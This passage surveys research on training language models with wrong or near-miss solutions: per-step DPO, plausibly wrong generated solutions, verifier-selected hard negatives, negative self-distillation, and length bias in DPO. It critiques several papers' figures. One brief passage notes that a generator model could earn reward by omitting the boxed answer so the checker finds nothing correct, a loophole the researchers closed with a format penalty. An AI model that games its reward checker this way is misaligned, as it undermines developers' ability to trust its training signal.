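
The most direct comparison of different kinds of wrong answer comes from Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* They trained two versions of Mistral-7B on ARC, a set of school science questions. One version learned to produce correct answers and the other to produce wrong ones. To answer a test question, the combined system chooses the option with the highest value of

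$$\log p_+(\text{answer})-\log p_-(\text{answer})$$

where p₊ is the probability under the version trained on correct answers and p₋ the probability under the version trained on wrong ones.

In one ARC question about which substance is a compound, the correct answer is table salt. A near-miss answer is "salt water", another option for the same question. An irrelevant answer is "reduce the energy requirements", a wrong option from a different ARC question. An unrelated answer is "is playing the piano", from HellaSwag, a test of everyday text completion.

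Mistral-7B scored 60.0% before training and 66.3% after training on correct answers alone. Adding the version trained on near-misses raised the score to 81.2%. Using unrelated wrong answers instead raised it to about 70%, and the system improved more when the wrong answers were more plausible. Both kinds of wrong answer came from ARC's wrong options, so the way test writers phrase those options can't explain why near-misses helped more.

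Most of the improvement came quickly, with nearly 15 points gained by going from 64 to 128 wrong answers. That is far too few examples to teach the model much science, and Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge but also gave high probability to plausible mistakes. Training on correct answers barely lowered the probability of those mistakes. The version trained on wrong answers gave the mistakes much higher probability and correct answers lower probability, so subtracting its score separated correct answers from mistakes.

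The system can only rank answers that someone supplies, and its two-part structure makes it hard to use for writing text. The answers were a few words long and included no working. The experiment therefore supports using near-misses to teach a model to recognize a correct answer, but does not show whether they help a model write a correct solution.

### Finding the step where a solution fails

A long wrong solution may contain many sound steps, and penalizing all of them wastes much of the training signal. Hyeonbin Hwang and colleagues proposed penalizing only the part up to the decisive mistake. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gave the method a theoretical basis, extended it and measured how it scales with more data.

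Per-step DPO starts from a wrong solution the model wrote. It then has the model complete the solution from each step (these completions are called rollouts) to find the first step after which the chance of success is lowest. The rejected response is the wrong solution cut off after that step, and the preferred response is a complete correct solution.

Suppose the model in the example succeeds 40% of the time when it continues from a sound beginning, but 2% after writing "divisible by 24". Setlur and colleagues use the chance that at least one of five completions is correct, which is 92% before the mistake and 10% after it. This measure puts most sound steps close to 100%, where estimates from a few samples vary less. The rejected response no longer includes the multiplications after the mistake, so training doesn't penalize them.

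If Q_i is the chance of success after step i, the advantage of that step is

$$A_i=Q_i-Q_{i-1}$$

For "divisible by 24" this is about −0.83. Setlur and colleagues prove that, for a particular distribution of pairs, DPO has the same optimum as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i e^{A_i/\beta}\,\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big]$$

which gives more weight to steps that improve the chance of success. The proof requires both responses in a pair to share an opening and differ only in the next step. The practical method uses a separate complete solution as the preferred response, so the case for it rests on experiments.

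For these experiments, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems similar to those in GSM8K and MATH, with solutions. DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B were then trained on them. Training a model on its own correct solutions worked as well as training it on the stronger models' solutions to twice as many problems. Adding per-step negatives worked as well as using eight times as many.

An eightfold saving in data corresponds to a much smaller gain in accuracy. When models were trained on the stronger models' solutions, their error rate scaled as D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of problems. Eight times as many problems would therefore reduce the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, for example from 60% to 54% on MATH.

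DPO on arbitrary pairs of correct and wrong solutions did not improve the model. Performance got worse as the number of problems grew, and tuning β did not fully prevent this. Choosing the pairs with the largest differences in wording did somewhat better, though not as well as per-step DPO. This counts against the idea that closer pairs are always better. One possible reason is that DPO's loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two responses, so training can reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. When two solutions are nearly the same, lowering the likelihood of one tends to lower the other's.

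Negatives can also undo bad habits that a model learns from training only on correct solutions. In one problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. One response reached the right answer even though it needlessly doubled 100 to get 200 before halving 100 to get 50.

To study such habits, Setlur and colleagues inserted misleading steps into solutions that still ended correctly. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had written the originals. Per-step DPO then raised its accuracy by more than 6%. An extended version also cuts off correct solutions at the first step with a low chance of success and uses the truncated solutions as rejected responses. On MATH, this lowered the error rate further at every dataset size.

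The method depends on completions that reveal the bad step. If the model has memorized its training problems, it reaches the right answer from almost any step, so bad steps look sound. In a test on finding paths through star-shaped graphs, per-step DPO helped models that had stopped supervised training early but not one that had trained too long.

### Training a model to write convincing mistakes

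*Plausible Negative Samples*, the method in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trains a separate model to write solutions that look right but end in a wrong answer. It reverses the usual reward:

$$r=\begin{cases}1+0.5\,q+0.5\,c & \text{well formed, wrong answer}\\ 0.5\,c & \text{well formed, correct answer}\\ -1 & \text{malformed}\end{cases}$$

Here q is a reward model's score for solution quality, rounded to one of 11 levels, and c is a language model's grade for relevance, consistency, instruction following and clean writing. Both lie between 0 and 1.

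Suppose the solution with the misapplied theorem scores 0.9 on both measures, so its reward is 1.9. An illogical solution with q = 0.1 and c = 0.3 gets 1.2, a perfect correct solution gets 0.5 and a malformed one gets −1. In a GRPO group of these four, the advantages are about +1.16, +0.51, −0.14 and −1.54, in the same order. Training reinforces both well-formed incorrect solutions, and it reinforces the convincing one more strongly.

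A response receives −1 unless it satisfies five layout rules and a language model finds actual calculations in it, not just a plan. Without this penalty, the model could earn a reward by leaving out the box, since the checker would find no correct answer.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way for 200 steps. They then used its solutions as the rejected responses in DPO for three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The preferred responses were the target models' own correct solutions. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks, five in mathematics and two in science:

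| Training after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.06 | 36.73 | 28.03 |
| Imitating wrong solutions | 43.27 | 36.44 | 26.77 |
| DPO with ordinary wrong responses | 44.41 | 32.32 | 27.44 |
| DPO with mistakes from a model trained with a language-model judge | 44.21 | 36.55 | 25.67 |
| DPO with plausible negatives | 45.59 | 37.36 | 28.31 |

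These averages are calculated from the paper's individual scores. The paper reports lower averages because it divides the sum of seven scores by eight. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reports averages of 39.43 after reinforcement learning and 39.89 with plausible negatives, a gain of 0.46 points.

The abstract nevertheless reports an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning. That number matches the difference between 39.89 and 37.86, where 37.86 is the printed average for imitating wrong solutions. With the averages divided correctly, plausible negatives add 0.52, 0.63 and 0.28 points to the three models. On Qwen2.5-7B, gains of 4.8 points on ARC and 3.7 on AIME 2024 outweighed losses on three other benchmarks, including 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond.

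The clearer result is that the other kinds of negative lowered the average for every model. Tests that removed parts of the reward agree with this. In these tests, the researchers applied DPO directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without reinforcement learning first:

| Negatives used | Average on mathematics |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 33.28 |
| Full reward | 34.53 |
| Without rounding the quality score | 32.34 |
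| Without the quality score | 32.32 |
| Without the format gate | 31.54 |
| Without the requirement to be wrong | 26.99 |

Removing any of these parts left the model worse than no DPO at all.

The paper also reports that the reward model scored plausible negatives almost as highly as correct solutions, but training had optimized the negatives for that score, so it isn't independent evidence of their quality. A separate language model's analysis of the mistakes is more informative. It found mostly false facts and misused theorems or definitions in the plausible negatives, but mostly faulty logic in ordinary wrong responses.

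### Selecting mistakes with a verifier

Developers can also search existing solutions for hard negatives. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, built a verifier that gives each solution six error scores and combines them:

$$W=0.25\,a+0.20\,l+0.15\,(n+m+s)+0.10\,o$$

The scores cover the final answer (a), contradictions (l), wrong formulas or arithmetic (n), departures from the meaning of a reference solution (m), missing or redundant steps (s), and the order of steps (o).

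In the paper's example, John buys four $3 notebooks at a 10% discount and pays with $20. The wrong solution correctly finds a total of $10.80, but then subtracts the undiscounted $12 from $20 and answers $8. With a = 1, l = 0.41 and low values for the rest, W is 0.37. The method accepts negatives with W between 0.3 and 0.7 and at least one high score for logic or structure. A wrong answer alone adds only 0.25 to W, so a solution never qualifies if the verifier detects no other error in it.

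The researchers started with about 600,000 solutions. They removed those that were empty, truncated, hopelessly wrong, or correct with no detectable faults, which left 280,000. From these they formed about 10,000 pairs.

Three 1.5-billion-parameter models were trained with DPO on either these hard-negative pairs or random pairs of correct and wrong solutions. On MATH, random pairs lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points, while hard negatives raised it by 1.5 to 1.9 points. On GSM8K, random pairs raised accuracy by less than a point, and hard negatives raised it by 2.3 to 3.8 points. The figures are averages over five runs for random pairs and three for hard negatives.

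The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of negatives, because the verifier-guided runs also weighted some pairs more heavily. The weighting works against part of the selection, since Lu and colleagues look for mistakes that the model makes confidently but give extra weight to solutions in which it has less confidence.

### Penalizing careless tokens

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, work with individual tokens instead of whole wrong solutions. The model first solves a problem, then writes a description of a careless student whose bad habit would spoil that solution. Two frozen copies of the original model assign a probability to each token of the solution. One copy sees only the problem, and the other also sees the description. The penalty for token y_t is

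$$\frac{G_t}{2-\pi_\theta(y_t)},\qquad G_t=\max\big(0,\ \pi_{\text{careless}}(y_t)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big)$$

Suppose the model wrote "24", and the description raises that token's probability from 0.25 to 0.60, so the gate G is 0.35. If the model wrote "12" and the description makes it less likely, G is zero and there is no penalty. The denominator weakens the penalty's effect on nearly certain tokens, such as punctuation. For a given G, the penalty affects a token's logit most when the token's probability is two-thirds. A KL term keeps the model close to its starting point.

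This method needs no correct answers or pairs. Pei and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on MATH problems and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. With thinking mode off, average accuracy rose by 2.3 points for the 1.7B model, 7.5 for the 4B model and 6.0 for the 8B model. Training the models to imitate a copy of themselves that had seen the correct solution added at most 1.1 points.

Replacing the description of a careless student with a random Wikipedia passage worked about as well, so the mistakes did not have to be carefully tailored. In a policy-gradient version of the training, irrelevant passages gave the best average at all three sizes. The gate may therefore find tokens that become more likely under any distraction, which differs from the usual argument for hard negatives.

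The trained 4B model also used reflective phrases such as "wait" more often, 7.5 times per response instead of 3.6. The paper doesn't give response lengths, so some of the gain may come from longer responses. The original 4B model already scored 75.8% on AIME 2024 with thinking mode on. With thinking mode off, training raised the score from 23.8% to 35.8%, so training may have restored some of the longer reasoning that the model could already produce. With thinking mode on, the average gain was 3.0 points, and more than half of that came from one benchmark.

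### Imitating wrong solutions

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, do the opposite of penalizing wrong solutions and train models to reproduce them. They had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems, then fine-tuned five models either on solutions marked correct or on solutions marked wrong. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests and three tests of general knowledge and reasoning:

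| Model | Mathematics, correct only | Mathematics, wrong only | General, correct only | General, wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6% | 37.2% | 41.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 51.1% |

In mathematics, neither kind of solution was consistently better, but outside mathematics, models trained on the "wrong" ones scored 10 to 15 points higher. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the variety of mistakes, which they say keeps models from learning narrow shortcuts. Training on a mixture of both kinds did almost as well on the general tests (65.6% for the 7B model), so the gap seems to come from leaving the "wrong" solutions out.

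Their own classification of the mistakes suggests a different explanation. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to assign a cause to each of 3,660 mathematics solutions marked wrong. It attributed 2,599 of them, or 71%, to the evaluation system, a category for wrong reference answers and for correct answers that the checker misread. If these labels are accurate, most of this training set consisted of correct solutions.

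The two sets would then differ mainly in what the checker could handle. Solutions with unusual answer formats would end up in the "wrong" set, and a model trained on more varied formats might do better on multiple-choice questions. No experiment has tested this. Wrong solutions to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, provide cleaner evidence because Gemini attributed only 23% of them to the evaluation system. Three models averaged 3 to 4 points higher in mathematics after training on these wrong solutions than after training on correct ones, one averaged about the same, and another averaged a point lower.

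The researchers' final method uses all the solutions and doesn't depend on the labels. It gives more weight to solutions whose loss fell least since the previous pass through the data. Compared with equal weights, this raised the average score of the 7B model trained on mathematics from 52.7% to 55.2% in mathematics and from 65.6% to 67.3% on the general tests.

### Correct solutions labelled as wrong

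Searching for hard negatives makes labelling errors more common, because a search for responses that resemble correct solutions also finds correct solutions that the checker wrongly rejected. Suppose 38% of the responses that a checker rejects are correct, as in the earlier example. If the search keeps all of these and a fifth of the wrong ones, 75% of the selected negatives are correct.

DPO then lowers the probability of valid solutions, which can greatly reduce accuracy. In the plausible-negatives experiment, when the generator's output no longer had to be wrong, average accuracy in mathematics fell 6.3 points below that of the model without DPO.

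Wrong reference answers cause a particular problem for per-step DPO. If every sound completion disagrees with the reference, the chance of success is zero after every step. The method then selects the opening step as the first with the lowest value and penalizes it, even though it is sound. Leaving out problems that the model never solves avoids this, but also removes hard problems. For other methods, a more tolerant second check of the chosen negatives can catch many of the errors, and it takes little work because the set is small.

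A label that is correct for the final answer can still mislead about the reasoning steps. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is why random pairs lowered MATH scores.

### Matching pairs for length and format

DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each response, so a difference in length can outweigh a difference in content. Suppose training changes the log-probability of every token in both responses by δ. The margin between the preferred and rejected responses, which DPO tries to increase, then changes by

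$$\beta\,\delta\,(L_w-L_l)$$

where L_w and L_l are their lengths.

On MATH500, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's incorrect responses were on average about 8,000 tokens longer than its correct ones. For a pair with this difference and β = 0.1, lowering each token's log-probability by 0.001 raises the margin by 0.8. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is right. The model can't lower every token's probability, because the probabilities at each position must add up to 1, but it can make tokens typical of long responses less likely. Su and colleagues showed, by training on unchecked pairs, that preference training can act on length alone.

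The effect is reversed in conversation, where people tend to prefer longer answers. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured it with a 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Nearly equal average lengths therefore don't guarantee that a model's answers won't grow longer, so developers also need to measure the length of the trained model's output.

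Park and colleagues reduce the effect by adding α(L_w − L_l) to the margin inside the loss, where L_w and L_l are the lengths in tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. If α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the margin grows by 1, as if the pair were already partly learned, and the initial update shrinks to about 54% of its usual size. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the update grows to 146%. At matched output lengths, this method raised the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred by nearly 20% in dialogue and 15% in summaries.

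Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer another explanation for the bias. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and find that the sizes of the derivatives have the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}$$

When DPO updates the model's parameters, it gives the log-probabilities of the two responses equal and opposite weights. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the ratio between the two probabilities cancels. The conclusion that DPO concentrates on a longer response because it usually has a much lower probability therefore doesn't hold. Length still matters because the longer response's log-probability is a sum over more tokens.

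The remedy multiplies the log-probability of every token beyond the length of the shorter response by a factor α between 0 and 1. Across three families of models trained on conversational data, responses were 10% to 40% shorter than with ordinary DPO. The method suits mathematics less well. If a correct solution has 1,000 tokens and a wrong one makes its mistake at token 4,000, a small α removes most of the penalty for the mistake.

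For mathematics, matching the two responses in each pair before training is safer. Developers can sample both responses from the same model with the same prompt, keep only finished responses with a boxed answer, and choose the wrong response closest in length to the correct one. Where lengths still differ, the correct response should be the longer one in about half of the pairs.

The studies of hard negatives in mathematics don't show that their pairs meet these conditions. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* takes preferred responses from the target model and rejected ones from a specially trained generator, so a model trained on them with DPO could learn to recognize the generator's style. Neither that paper nor Lu and colleagues report the lengths of their pairs. Per-step DPO pairs a complete solution with a truncated one, so their lengths differ by design. Some of the advantage over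 random pairs in these studies may therefore come from length or format rather than the mistakes.
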